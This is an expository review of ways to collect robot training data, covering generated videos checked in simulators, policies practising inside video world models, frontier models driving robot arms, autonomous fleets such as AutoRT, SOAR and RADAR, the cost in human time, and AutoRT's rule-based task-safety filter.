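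Many filters look at only a few frames of each video. The *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a robot model trained partly on generated videos with inferred movements. Its filter gives Gemini 16 frames of each video to judge whether the robot follows the instruction, and 8 to judge whether the movement is plausible. A separate program then checks the motion in short clips, which should catch some faults between the sampled frames.

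Running the inferred movements on a robot shows how much these faults affect performance. *RobotAPO* (2026) did this with 51 unfiltered videos from a video model that had been adapted to the robot in the ordinary way. Only 17 attempts completed the pick-and-place task. After further training to favour physically sound videos, 33 did.

*RoboWM-Bench* (2026) ran a similar test in a simulator and found that realistic-looking videos did not always yield workable movements. Long tasks, such as putting an object in a drawer, were harder than short ones because errors built up from one stage to the next. Videos of human hands worked better than videos of robots, probably because internet footage contains many more hands than robots, and the models draw hands with steadier shapes.

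### Discarding the videos that fail in a simulator

In *Grounded-Dreamer*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a physics simulator to check each generated episode. They first photograph the real scene, reconstruct its objects in 3D and match the simulated camera to the real one. A language-model agent, starting from templates that people supply, writes scripts that collect 100 to 150 simulated episodes per task, so people do not have to demonstrate the task. The researchers mask out everything in these episodes except the arm and the relevant objects, then use them to train the video model and the inverse dynamics model.

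To produce new episodes, the software places the objects at random in the simulator, and an image model turns the simulated scene into a realistic first frame. The video model generates the rest of the video from that frame, and the inverse dynamics model infers the movements. Because the software has a record of each object's position, it can replay those movements in the simulator and keep the episode only if the task succeeds. Jiang and colleagues illustrate one case in which the video shows the task succeeding, but in the replay the gripper is in the wrong place and the attempt fails.

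They tested the resulting data on a real Franka arm with two policies, the relatively small Diffusion Policy and the large VLA π0.5. The table gives averages over their seven tasks, with 20 attempts per task.

| Training data | Diffusion Policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated episodes with simulator images | 4% | 9% |
| Generated episodes, 50% verified by replay | 21% | 24% |
| Generated episodes, 80% verified | 33% | 42% |
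| Generated episodes, all verified | 43% | 55% |
| 50 human demonstrations per task | 54% | 64% |
| Verified generated episodes plus 5 human demonstrations | 53% | 66% |

About 45% of the generated episodes succeeded in replay. An unfiltered dataset would therefore resemble the one in the second row, and checking every episode roughly doubled the success rate. At that rate of replay success, getting 50 usable episodes requires generating about 111 (50 / 0.45).

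The table doesn't show how much the failed episodes themselves lower the success rate. If the total stayed at 50 per task, as in the main comparison, the half-verified set had only 25 good episodes, and having fewer good episodes would lower the rate anyway. Training a policy on those 25 alone would have separated the two effects.

The last row is the most useful in practice. Training on five human demonstrations alone gave success rates of 9% and 14%, but adding the generated episodes roughly matched the results from 50 human demonstrations. Generated data also helped when Jiang and colleagues changed the surroundings. π0.5 averaged 49% after training on generated episodes, compared with 16% after training on human ones. However, they had deliberately varied the lighting and tablecloths in the generated images but not in the human recordings.

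The check depends on how accurate the simulator is. If the simulated drawer slides too easily, a push that is too weak for the real one will pass. Needing a simulator also removes part of the appeal of generated video. Jang and colleagues recommend DreamGen for jobs such as folding towels and wiping up liquids because simulators handle them badly, so a simulated replay of these jobs would be hard to trust. Gao and colleagues suggest that recording real demonstrations may remain more efficient for tasks with complex contact.

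### Practising inside a video model

DreamGen's video model takes an instruction and generates the movement. Other video models take the robot's movements as input and predict what the camera will show. A policy can practise by trial and error with such a model. The policy chooses a movement, the video model renders the result, and the policy chooses its next movement from that image. This requires no inverse dynamics model, because the policy supplies the movements.

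The video model may show success whatever the robot does. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *World-VLA-Loop* that existing models often showed a successful grasp when given a movement that would have narrowly missed. They trace this to robot datasets, which consist mostly of successes because people collect them for robots to imitate. A model trained on them has few examples of failure, such as a hand closing beside a cup instead of around it.

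They built a dataset that mixes successful episodes with near-successes, in which a small error in the hand's position spoils the attempt. It contains 35,000 simulated episodes for general training and about 50 successes and 50 failures for each new task. To test the effect, they gave the video model recorded movements and compared the outcome in its video with the real outcome. The two agreed in 90% of cases on their real-robot tasks. When they left out the near-successes, agreement fell to 54%, barely better than chance.

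World-VLA-Loop's video model also predicts the reward. Its training minimises

L = L_video + λ Σ (r̂_t − r_t)²

where L_video measures errors in the images, r̂_t is the predicted reward at step t, r_t is the true one (1 for success, 0 for failure), and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Learning to predict the reward also improved the images. Without it, agreement on the real tasks fell from 90% to 80%, and it fell further on two simulated ones.

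During practice, the policy makes groups of eight attempts, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If three of the eight succeed, the average is 0.375, so in the simplest version each success counts as +0.625 and each failure as −0.375. If the video model showed success every time, all eight scores would equal the average and the policy would learn nothing. The policy would learn bad movements if the video model showed success for only some of them.

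The second problem occurred in the first round of practice, on a task that involved pushing a cube into a dustpan. The policy learned to move the robot's hand in front of the cube because the video model did not render the consequences of that movement accurately. Liu and colleagues then ran the policy on the real robot, added its successes and failures to the dataset, retrained the video model and repeated the practice. In the second round the policy pushed more accurately. The real attempts correct the video model where the policy had exploited it, which gives the policy better practice. PlayWorld, another project, obtains such failures from robots that play without a person controlling them.

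| Real task | Before practice | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a plate | 4 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Push a cube into a dustpan | 8 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 16 of 30 |

The second round added four successes to each task, which could easily be chance with 30 attempts, so the evidence that repeating the cycle helps is weaker than the evidence for an overall improvement. On the cube task, the predicted rewards matched the true outcome in only 78% of tests.

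Practice for one task took 25 to 35 hours, and adapting the video model took up to four hours on eight H100 processors. The images deteriorate as a video gets longer and are too blurred to use after about 300 frames. Three hundred frames is enough for putting a cup on a plate, but a chore with several stages would need more.

### How far video models are from being simulators

Reward functions like RoboGen's read positions and joint angles directly from the physics simulator. In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined 163 papers that present world models and found that only six offered a way to look up objects' states or physical properties while the model runs. With the others, the reward has to come from the images or from a prediction, as in World-VLA-Loop, and either can be wrong.

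The same survey reports that world models have improved at responding to a user's actions, enough to replace a simulator in some settings. But it argues that they reproduce visual patterns from their training data and do not calculate physical laws. As a result, the same movement can have different consequences at different times. An engineer checking whether a change to the policy helped would have to run each test many times to average out this variation.

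Groups also use these models to test policies, where errors matter less than in training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that a learned simulator may be good enough to rank policies but unsafe for improving them, because training can exploit its mistakes. The policy that moved in front of the cube is an example. Ranking only compares existing policies, while trial-and-error training searches for behavior that the model scores too highly.

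Cameras do not record touch, which is part of the difficulty. *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026) added readings from fingertip sensors to a world model, which then kept track of objects hidden behind the robot's hand. Plans made with this model succeeded up to 35% more often on tasks such as pushing, wiping and stacking, but no more often on simply reaching for something. Internet video has no such readings, so people have to collect them with robots.

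*World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a trend from separate video and inverse dynamics models towards single models that predict images and movements together. One of these is DreamZero, which several of DreamGen's developers presented in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026). It has 14 billion parameters and controls a robot directly, producing a short series of movements about seven times a second. In tests on new tasks and in new environments, it made more than twice as much progress on average as leading VLAs.

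DreamZero also limits how far errors accumulate by replacing its predicted images with real ones from the robot's camera after each series of movements. If it wrongly predicts that the robot has grasped a cup, the next camera images correct the mistake. A video model that generates a whole training episode receives no real images along the way, so a false grasp in the first second remains in every later frame.

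## Having a frontier model drive the arm to record demonstrations

When a frontier model drives a real arm, the cameras record what actually happened. If the gripper closes beside the cup, the cup stays on the table, and the next image shows the model that it has to try again. The computer logs each command as it goes to the motors, so there is no need to infer the movements afterwards.

A slow model can still record useful demonstrations, because a policy learns from pairs of images and movements, which don't include the time the model spent choosing each movement. Kim and colleagues timed a one-hour session in which GPT-6 Astra moved the arm for 2 minutes and 40 seconds and spent the rest of the hour looking and reasoning. An engineer can cut out the pauses and train a policy on what remains. The policy in their study predicts about a third of a second of motion at a time, without waiting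 for Astra.

### Five demonstrations and one hour

Kim and colleagues used an SO-101 arm, which has five joints and a gripper. For each task, they gave the model five human demonstrations and prompted it to study them, look at the scene, act, and adjust to what the cameras showed. They also instructed it to check the result against a written success condition and save every attempt with its images, joint readings and commands. Only attempts that passed the check were to go into the training set.

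Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 controlled the arm in four tasks, with ten trials per task, a one-hour limit per trial and no human help. Astra stacked cups in 8 of 10 trials, and Fable 5 completed the claw-machine task, a simple pick-and-place job, in 6 of 10. Astra closed a lid in only 2 trials, and Fable 5 in none. Success rates were also low for folding a cloth.

All five demonstrations were successful, so they showed little about what to do when the lid sits slightly off its rim. Kim and colleagues therefore added short recordings of corrections, such as a gripper starting to one side of a cube and moving into line with it. With 16 of these for the lid, Astra closed it in 5 of 10 trials and Fable 5 closed it in 2 of 10. With eight for the cups, Astra stacked them every time. A rise from 2 to 5 successes in ten trials could be luck, but success rates improved across the tasks.

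Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Embo-Harness*, offer an explanation for the trouble with lids. They asked Astra to estimate the positions of objects in 20 simulated scenes. With the most reasoning and the sharpest images they tried, its median error was 7 centimetres, and only 28% of its estimates fell within 5 centimetres of the object. When the arm first moved closer, the median error dropped to 5.5 centimetres. These errors often made Astra's first grasp miss, and it then looked again and corrected. That works for a block on an open table but less well for putting a flower stem in a vase, where the tilted wrist camera may not show the opening.

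### What a usable episode costs

Kim and colleagues collected their training episodes in separate runs, without the one-hour limit, and some episodes took more than 100 minutes. The model kept earlier episodes in its context and saved useful stretches of movement to reuse. On the lid task, time and API cost both fell by more than half between the first successful episode and the second. On cup stacking, the API cost fell from about $18 to about $7 between the second success and the third. Later episodes mostly stayed cheaper, but it isn't certain that the accumulated examples caused the fall, because there was no comparison run that discarded the earlier episodes.

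These figures leave out failed attempts, as well as preparation and later processing. Anyone budgeting for such a collection has to put the failures back. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, each success comes with (1 − p)/p failures on average, so the cost of one usable episode is

C = c_s + ((1 − p)/p) × c_f

where c_s is the cost of a successful attempt and c_f the cost of a failed one. Kim and colleagues don't report p or c_f for their collection runs. The next table takes $7 for a success and tries several values for the other two.

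| Success rate | Failures per success | Cost if a failure also costs $7 | Cost if a failure costs $14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 | $8.75 | $10.50 |
| 50% | 1 | $14 | $21 |
| 20% | 4 | $35 | $63 |

The last column may be more accurate, because a successful attempt ends when the task is done, while a failing one can continue until a person or a timer stops it.

The same formula works for robot time. If a successful lid closing takes 30 minutes and each failure takes an hour, then at 2 successes in 10, a usable episode takes 270 minutes on average, and 20 of them take 90 hours. At 5 in 10, a usable episode takes 90 minutes, and 20 take 30 hours. On these assumptions, 16 short recordings of corrections would save 60 hours on the arm, which makes them more worthwhile than negotiating lower API prices. Someone also has to remove the lid and reset the scene after each attempt, so both c_s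 and c_f should include that labour.

### What the policy learned from the recordings

To test the recordings as training data, Kim and colleagues compared π0.5 trained on 20 human demonstrations and 20 Astra episodes per task with π0.5 trained on 40 human demonstrations per task.

| Task | 20 human + 20 generated | 40 human |
|---|---|---|
| Claw machine | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Stack cups | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
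| Fold a cloth | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Close a lid | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Total | 41 of 80 | 41 of 80 |

The equal totals are encouraging, though 80 trials cannot establish that the two training sets are equally good. A bigger gap in the evidence is that Kim and colleagues did not train a policy on the 20 human demonstrations alone. If that policy had also scored about 41, Astra's episodes would have added nothing. They acknowledge this and say they are collecting more episodes to train policies on generated data only. Human effort also fell by less than half, because people still recorded 8 to 16 corrections for each task.

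The trained policy does better with Astra supervising it. Astra looks at three camera views and gives the policy short instructions, and the policy makes the movements. The combined system completed 52 of 80 trials, compared with 41 for the policy alone. Its successful trials were also 40% to 60% shorter than when Astra drove the arm by itself. Folding a cloth took 16.3 minutes instead of 31.4, with the same success rate of 55%.

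The speed helped in a crossword game, where the robot had an hour to place lettered cubes on a grid. It earned two points for each cube in its intended square and two for each valid word. Astra alone averaged 8.0 points over five games, while Astra directing a policy trained on Astra's recordings averaged 14.4. In a separate test of single placements without retries, the combined system was no more accurate, succeeding in 10 of 20 compared with 13 of 20 for Astra alone. But it spent about 9 minutes of a timed hour moving the arm, more than three times as long as Astra alone, so it could miss more often and still score higher.

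Supervision doesn't always help. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, found that even the best supervising models usually did slightly worse than the trained policy alone, although they helped on tasks the policy couldn't do. Wu and colleagues found that results depend on how the supervising model and the policy share the work. When Astra could hand control to a VLA whenever it chose, it did so too readily, and success on 20 simulated tasks fell from 54 of 60 trials to 35. Success rose to 58 when the VLA proposed every movement and Astra corrected it.

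### Choosing from a list of moves, or writing programs

Researchers were using general models to record demonstrations before Astra. In *Manipulate-Anything*, Duan, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used vision-language models to produce robot movements for 7 real and 14 simulated tasks, without hand-designed skills or access to the objects' exact positions. They report that policies trained on these movements were more robust than policies trained on human demonstrations. Their method was limited to objects that stay still.

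More recent systems differ in how much of the movement they leave to the model. In *Show-Harness* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the model picks from nine options: six directions, grasp, release and done. Software written for the robot turns "left" into a step of 2 centimetres, or 4 while the target is out of the wrist camera's view. With these options and no demonstrations, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 89 of 100 pick-and-place trials on a real arm. Two systems in which a model writes programs to control the robot completed 44 and 57.

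A person can choose from the same list with a keyboard, so human and model sessions produce the same kind of recording. Chen and colleagues gathered 164 real episodes from both kinds of session and trained a small vision-language model with 2 billion parameters to pick the next move. It completed 86 of the 100 trials, while π0.5, trained on the same episodes converted into continuous movements, completed 39. With so few episodes, the form of the recorded movements made a great difference. Because the training set mixes both sources, the result doesn't show how useful the model-driven episodes would be alone.

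Chen and colleagues also recorded 19 episodes of recovery from a bad grasp and trimmed each one to just the correction. The same trimming could also help with episodes driven by a frontier model. Kim and colleagues expect the corrections in Astra's episodes to teach the policy to recover from errors, but a policy that copies a whole episode will also copy the miss before the correction.

The list of moves also has a safety benefit. Kim and colleagues ask the model in the prompt to respect the arm's limits, while the software in Show-Harness blocks any step that would leave the permitted workspace. However, the list has no moves for pressing gently or twisting until something clicks. Halving the step to 1 centimetre raised Gemini's success rate at stacking blocks and inserting pegs from 60% to 82%, but smaller steps require more calls to the model.

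Other groups give the model less direct control of the arm. In *Guava* (2026), a frontier model calls tools, such as one that returns an object's position, and the recorded calls train a compact model to do the same. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents run the training itself. They reset the scene, run the policy, check the outcome and rewrite the training code to address failures. *ENPIRE* reports 99% success on real tasks that include sorting pins into a box and cutting a zip tie, which are well beyond what Astra managed with a lid. This approach uses the expensive reasoning to improve the policy instead of to choose each movement, and it automates the resets that people would otherwise do by hand.

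### Can frontier models control robots?

In February 2026, *AgenticLab* called it an open question how reliably general models could support manipulation on real robots. In July, Berman and colleagues reported that models sending movement commands to a simulated arm finished between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks. They suggested that even this success rate might make the models a useful source of training data. At 5.5%, each usable episode would come with about 17 failures, which is tolerable in a simulator but impractical on a real arm.

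By November, Wu and colleagues had Astra completing 83.3% of the 120 tabletop tasks in RoboLab, a simulated benchmark on which π0.5 completes 28.0%. RoboLab differs from the benchmark used for the earlier result, so comparing the two results doesn't directly measure progress. They had also tuned their system on 20 RoboLab tasks, and it can use a VLA's suggestions. On a real arm, with no demonstrations, the system succeeded in 15 of 20 trials. It stacked blocks and packed fruit every time, put flowers in a vase in 3 of 5 trials and turned on a toy tap in 2 of 5.

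Frontier models can therefore control an arm well enough to record simple demonstrations if ordinary software does part of the work. Wu and colleagues tested Astra without inverse kinematics, the standard calculation that converts a hand position into joint angles. Astra had to output the joint angles itself, and its success rate fell from 43.3% to 20.0%. In a later version of the system, removing the wrist camera cut the success rate from 65.0% to 30.0%. Astra's strengths are deciding where the hand should go and noticing when it has gone to the wrong place.

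Frontier models still cannot control robots that need continuous commands. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested could issue only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without reasoning. No model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor, even when the simulator was paused between commands. An arm working over a table can stop while the model generates its next command, because the objects on the table stay where they are. Before choosing this method, an engineer should check whether the task can be interrupted for several seconds at any point without spoiling it. Putting a cup in a drawer can be interrupted this way, unlike catching a falling cup.

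## Letting robots choose and attempt tasks in real buildings

When a model only chooses the task and the robot carries it out with its existing skills, one person can supervise several robots, although many attempts fail.

*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes the first large trial of this approach. Google DeepMind ran 53 robots over seven months in the offices, kitchens and cafeterias of four buildings. At the peak, more than 20 worked at once. Each robot had one arm, a head camera and a mobile base.

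### How AutoRT ran an attempt

In each new building, software makes a map that links positions to the objects seen there. Engineers set the boundaries of the area but don't enter the locations of objects. Setting up the system in a new building took less than a day.

The robot first drives to a place drawn at random from the map. The draw favours objects similar to those on a fixed list of about 70 names, such as "sponge" and "paper cup", to steer the robots towards easier tasks. The list also includes "human" and "socket", although AutoRT's rules required the robots to avoid people and electrical items. A single name has little effect on an average over 70, but it is worth checking such a list for these conflicts before reusing it.

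The software also draws one of three controllers for the attempt:

- a scripted routine that picks up a named object;
- RT-2, a VLA from Google;
- a person teleoperating the robot.

The odds depend on staffing. If one person looks after three robots, the software asks for teleoperation less than a third of the time.

A VLM then describes the scene and names five objects in it. A language model uses this description to propose tasks that suit the chosen controller. The script gets only "pick" tasks, RT-2 gets simple ones such as opening or closing something, and the person gets tasks that need more dexterity. In response to a second prompt, the language model assigns each proposed task to a controller or rejects it with a reason, such as needing two arms. Both prompts include a list of rules called a robot constitution. In the cup-and-drawer example, "pick cup" could go to the script and "close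 drawer" to RT-2, while a person would handle the whole chore.

The robot picks one of the accepted tasks at random, attempts it, and then starts again. It can drive to a new scene, so it often doesn't have to wait for someone to tidy the old one.

Ahn and colleagues judged 62 of 75 unfiltered task proposals feasible. Pairing random verbs with visible objects gave 39 feasible tasks out of 75, along with nonsense such as "open keyboard". But the model proposes tasks only for what the camera shows, so most tasks proposed in an office are office tasks. To add variety, staff gathered more than 100 objects, such as plastic toys and soda cans, and put out a different selection every day.

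### What the 77,000 episodes contained

Ahn and colleagues report the number of episodes and the success rate for each controller. Multiplying the two gives the number of successes.

| Controller | Episodes | Success rate | Successes | Share of all successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted picking | 73,293 | 21% | about 15,400 | 86% |
| Teleoperation | 3,060 | 82% | about 2,500 | 14% |
| RT-2 | 936 | 4.7% | about 44 | 0.2% |
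| Total | 77,289 | 23% | about 17,900 | 100% |

The 77,000 episodes contain about 18,000 successes. In most of these, a script made the same simple movement, lowering the gripper to the object, closing it and lifting it 25 centimetres. RT-2 did so badly in the unfamiliar surroundings that the team used it less often.

The dataset includes more than 6,650 different instructions, with fewer than three successes per instruction on average. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that data spread this thinly are hard to learn from.

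Ahn and colleagues first tested the data by retraining the RT-1 policy on an equal mix of its original data and AutoRT's. Its success at picking objects up from different heights rose from 0 of 24 attempts to 3 of 24, and at wiping from 1 of 10 to 3 of 10. With only the teleoperated AutoRT episodes, the scores were 0 of 24 and 2 of 10. They take this as a sign that the autonomous episodes were useful, but the evidence is weak. If the original and retrained policies were equally good, three successes in their 48 picking attempts would all belong to the retrained policy about one time in eight.

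### How many robots one person can watch

Each person supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones, which were easier to watch. These limits were partly due to the safety rules, which required at least one person to keep all the robots in sight unless barriers surrounded the work area. The robots paused if the force on a joint passed a threshold, and anyone could stop them with a physical emergency button. Staff removed hazardous objects beforehand, and teleoperators checked each task before performing it.

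The success rates show how much this supervision gained. Suppose that all attempts take equally long. A person driving one robot gets 0.82 successes per attempt, while a person watching k robots run the script gets 0.21k successes in the same time. The two are equal when

k = 0.82 / 0.21 ≈ 3.9

At AutoRT's usual ratio of robots to people, a person supervising scripted picks collected about as many successes per hour as a person teleoperating one robot, and the teleoperated movements were more varied. Supervising eight stationary robots would yield twice as many successes. If the robots ran RT-2 instead of the scripted policy, one person would have to supervise about 17 of them to match teleoperation.

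The comparison is rough because scripted picks may be quicker than teleoperated tasks. AutoRT's supervisors could also drive one robot while others ran the script, in which case the scripted successes were in addition to the teleoperated ones. Still, a better policy matters as much as a larger fleet, because doubling the script's success rate would have the same effect as doubling the number of robots each person can watch.

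### Practising at a table overnight

Later projects reduced the need for supervision by moving the robots from open buildings to fixed tables. *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2024) describes SOAR, which ran five small robot arms. Plexiglass barriers kept objects from falling off the tables overnight. AutoRT was designed to collect varied data, while SOAR also used its data to improve the policy that had collected them.

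SOAR's VLM was poor at judging what the arm could do and might suggest opening a microwave that was out of reach. People therefore wrote a list of possible tasks, and the model decided which of them made sense in the current scene. It would propose opening a drawer, for example, only if the drawer was closed. From the feasible tasks, the software picked the one with the highest value of

√( log(N + 1) / (n + 1) )

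where n is the number of past attempts at that task and N is the total for all the feasible tasks. Since N is the same for every candidate, the rule simply picks the task with the fewest attempts.

An image model then edits the camera's current view to show what the scene should look like a little later, and the policy tries to match that picture. This happens five times per attempt. A VLM judges whether each attempt succeeded, and SOAR retrains the policy on the attempts it judges successful.

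Training the policy on goal images instead of words makes wrong labels less harmful. If the judge wrongly accepts a failed attempt to open a drawer, a policy trained on words will copy the failure. SOAR uses later images from the same recording as goals, so its policy learns to reach the position the arm actually reached. In a comparison on six tasks, with training data from all the scenes, SOAR's policy succeeded 65% of the time, while a policy trained on words succeeded 28% of the time.

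After about 120 robot hours of practice, average success across ten scenes rose from 28% to 57%. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate policy for each scene and tested it in the scene where it had practised, so the result shows that a robot can adapt to a particular table, but not how well it would do at a new one.

In *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a VLM generates a short instruction from an image of the table and the VLA π0.5 attempts it, so the system needs no fixed list of tasks. It ran for up to eight hours without a person present. Limits on each joint prevent sudden movements, and the arm has to stay within a conservative workspace. Before proposing a task, the VLM checks whether any object has left a taped square on the table. If one has, the next task is to move it back towards the centre.

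Yin and colleagues use the prompt to encourage the VLM to vary its wording, because unusual instructions such as "flip the block upside down" make the VLA behave in more varied ways. Many of these attempts fail, but the team uses the recordings to train a world model, which needs failures as well as successes, as in World-VLA-Loop.

They compared data from robot play with data collected by people on the same setup. Each video model received the recorded movements from 533 test clips and predicted the camera images. The table gives the visible difference between the predicted and real images for four kinds of clip. Lower is better, and 0 means identical.

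| Training data | Success | Missed grasp | Slip | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations, 6 hours | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Free play by people, 6 hours | 0.086 | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.080 |
| Robot play, 6 hours | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| Robot play, 30 hours | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.072 | 0.076 |

With six hours of data, robot play and human demonstrations were about equally good for predicting successes, but the error on missed grasps was about 18% lower with robot play. Increasing the data from 6 to 30 hours improved predictions of successes and slips but hardly changed those of missed grasps or collisions. The test may favour robot play somewhat, because 122 of the clips came from π0.5, the VLA that had done the playing.

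The better video model was also better for training policies. Yin and colleagues started with policies trained on ten or fewer demonstrations and improved them by trial and error inside the video model. The tasks were taking a carrot out of a bowl and folding a towel. They report that success on the real robot improved by up to 65%, based on 20 trials for each version of the policy. The size of this gain is uncertain because their introduction compares the result with the starting policy, while their results section compares it with a policy that practised in a video model trained on human demonstrations.

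All of this took place in a laboratory, and Yin and colleagues say that extending it to other settings is an open challenge. The method also needs a policy already good enough to play with objects and retrieve them.

### Putting things back

Resetting the scene is the main practical bottleneck. Once a robot has put a cup in a drawer, it can't practise the task again until someone takes the cup out. AutoRT's robots could drive to another scene. SOAR avoids resets by proposing a task that suits the changed scene, such as taking out the object the arm has just put away.

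But a robot that always moves on may seldom return to the situation it most needs to practise. In *RADAR*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have a VLM plan each task together with its reversal, which undoes the latest change first. If the task is to open a drawer, put a cup in and close the drawer, the reversal is to open the drawer, take the cup out and close the drawer. For each step, the VLM picks a similar human demonstration from a small library, and the policy adapts it to the objects on the table.

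What RADAR saves depends on the outcome:

- If the task and the reset both succeed, it saves both recordings and repeats the task. The reset is a useful demonstration in itself, in this case of taking a cup out of a drawer.
- If the task succeeds but the reset fails, it saves only the recording of the task and makes a new plan for the altered scene.
- If the task fails, it discards the recording and makes a new plan.

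Wang and colleagues criticise SOAR for having no way to restore the scene, but RADAR also plans from the changed scene when a reset fails. Discarding failed attempts suits imitation learning, but a team that wants to train a world model would do better to keep them.

The evidence for the automatic resets is thin. In the simulated tests, which had ten attempts per task, Wang and colleagues restored the scene with the simulator's own data so that they could measure the forward tasks separately. On a real arm, they give examples such as folding a towel but no success rates. They also point out that errors compound, because a full cycle needs both the task and the reset to succeed:

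p_cycle ≈ p_task × p_reset

If a task and the task that undoes it each succeed 80% of the time, 64% of cycles restore the scene. If p is the fraction of cycles that restore the scene, the robot completes an average of p/(1 − p) cycles before the first failure, or about 1.8 in this case. If each task succeeds 95% of the time, the average is about 9. Even then, a robot that completes 20 cycles an hour would need a new plan or a person's help about twice an hour.

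Some tasks can't be undone. A robot can't put spilled coffee back in the cup or rejoin a cut zip tie, so someone has to supply fresh materials.

### Fleets that learn from their own work

A large fleet can collect data quickly even if people still do the resets. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) proposes fleet-scale reinforcement learning for general-purpose policies, using the experience of robots already at work. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) gives detailed results for up to 96 two-armed robots. These robots didn't choose their tasks, because each task had its own training fleet, which practised it repeatedly. The longest task involved packing a phone, case, charger, cable and manual into a box.

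The starting policy, trained on human demonstrations and corrections, packed the phone successfully in 79.2% of trials. People supplied no movements after that. After each failure, the software takes up to three seconds of the recording, ending just before the attempt stopped. It then compares camera images and joint positions to find about ten successful attempts with a similar stretch. The policy copies only successful movements, and it trains more often on these matching stretches.

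The success rate rose to 98.3% with 96 robots, measured over 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data. People teleoperating the same kind of robot succeeded in 75.0% of trials. Across all five tasks, the average success rate rose from 81.0% to 97.3%.

Smaller fleets did less well. Training with 16 robots gave 86.7% on the phone task, and training with eight made the policy worse than it was at the start. The paper suggests that a small fleet may not produce successes that match all the ways the policy fails. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data. The results don't show whether a small fleet could catch up by running longer.

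Robots also break down. In the 96-robot run, a fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, or about once every 35 hours for each robot. Because the software restarted only the affected robot, faults took up 1.3% of total robot time, or about 27 minutes per fault. If every fault had stopped the whole fleet for that long, the robots would have spent more time stopped than working.

### Counting the human time

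The fleet still needed operators to reset the scene after each attempt, label the outcome and repair hardware. If an attempt lasts e minutes and the reset and label take r minutes of a person's time, one person can keep at most

k = (e + r) / r

robots busy. Packing the phone takes two to three minutes. Suppose that unpacking the box, laying out its contents and recording the result takes 30 seconds. One person could then serve six robots, and 96 robots would need 16 people working without a break. If the reset takes a minute, they would need 28. A faster policy makes this worse, because each robot finishes sooner and needs a reset more often.

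Reports of autonomous collection can easily leave out work like this. A fair measure adds up all the human time and divides it by the number of usable episodes:

h = (watching + driving + resetting + labelling + setup + repairs) / usable episodes

In a hypothetical eight-hour shift, one person watches four robots. Each robot makes 20 scripted attempts an hour and succeeds 21% of the time, for a total of 640 attempts and about 134 successes. Watching alone takes 480 minutes, or 3.6 minutes per success. Setup, repairs and swapping objects might add 90 minutes, and labelling every attempt at 15 seconds each would add 160. The total would then be 730 minutes, or 5.4 minutes per success. Failures have to be labelled too, because someone must look at an attempt to know that it failed.

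Time spent watching robots counts as human labour even when nothing goes wrong. A supervisor who must keep every robot in sight can't do much else, so counting only the minutes spent touching a robot would make AutoRT seem to need almost no human labour. Running robots overnight behind barriers saves watching time, but the evening setup and morning tidying still count. If a block gets stuck out of reach during the night, the remaining hours may yield little usable data.

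The total should also include human work done before the robots start. RADAR needs two to five demonstrations, while the 96-robot fleet began with a policy that had required both demonstrations and corrections. This work is a small share of the total if the robots then run for months, but it can make up most of the total in a short trial.

Gao and colleagues warn that although fewer human interventions may cut costs, withholding necessary help can make a system less safe or prevent it from finishing the task. Recording the reason for each intervention would show whether the total is falling because the robots need less help or because nobody is responding when they need it.

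## Screening proposed tasks for danger

A language model that proposes tasks for a robot at a cluttered desk may suggest cutting paper with the scissors lying there. AutoRT can stop that task before the robot moves by including a set of rules, called a robot constitution, in two prompts. The rules in the first prompt should keep the model from proposing the task. If they don't, the model can still reject it in response to the second prompt.

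The filtering prompt that Ahn and colleagues publish contains the rules, a summary of what each controller can do, some worked examples and the proposed tasks, but not the description of the scene, which appears only in the first prompt. If the task is "move the cup", the filter therefore cannot detect whether the cup is full of hot coffee.

### AutoRT's constitution

The robot constitution has four categories of rules:

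- Foundational rules adapt Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The robot may not injure a human being. It must protect itself, unless that would injure someone. It must obey orders, unless they conflict with either of those duties.
- Safety rules exclude tasks that involve people, animals or other living things, sharp objects such as knives, and electrical objects such as computers.
- Embodiment rules describe the robot's limits. It can't lift anything heavier than a book or do jobs that need two arms.
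- A guidance rule leaves space for an optional request from a person, such as collecting gardening tasks.

Asimov ranked obedience above self-protection. Ahn and colleagues swapped the two because they thought people were more likely to endanger the robots with a careless request than the robots were to endanger people. The swap suits data collection, where refusing an order means losing one episode of data but obeying it could destroy a robot. They also dropped Asimov's clause against allowing harm through inaction, since their robots could do little to prevent harm.

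Some of the worked examples in the filtering prompt conflict with its rules. One accepts putting beans into a coffee grinder, although most coffee grinders are electrical. Another accepts pouring a kettle into a plant without specifying the water's temperature. A model may follow the examples instead of the rules, so anyone who adapts such a prompt should check each example against every rule.

### What the filter missed

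Ahn and colleagues tested the filter in ordinary use by labelling 259 proposals from 64 scenes. They counted a task as unsuitable if it was unsafe or the robot couldn't do it.

| | Accepted by the filter | Rejected by the filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 200 | 28 | 228 |
| Unsuitable | 14 | 17 | 31 |
| Total | 214 | 45 | 259 |

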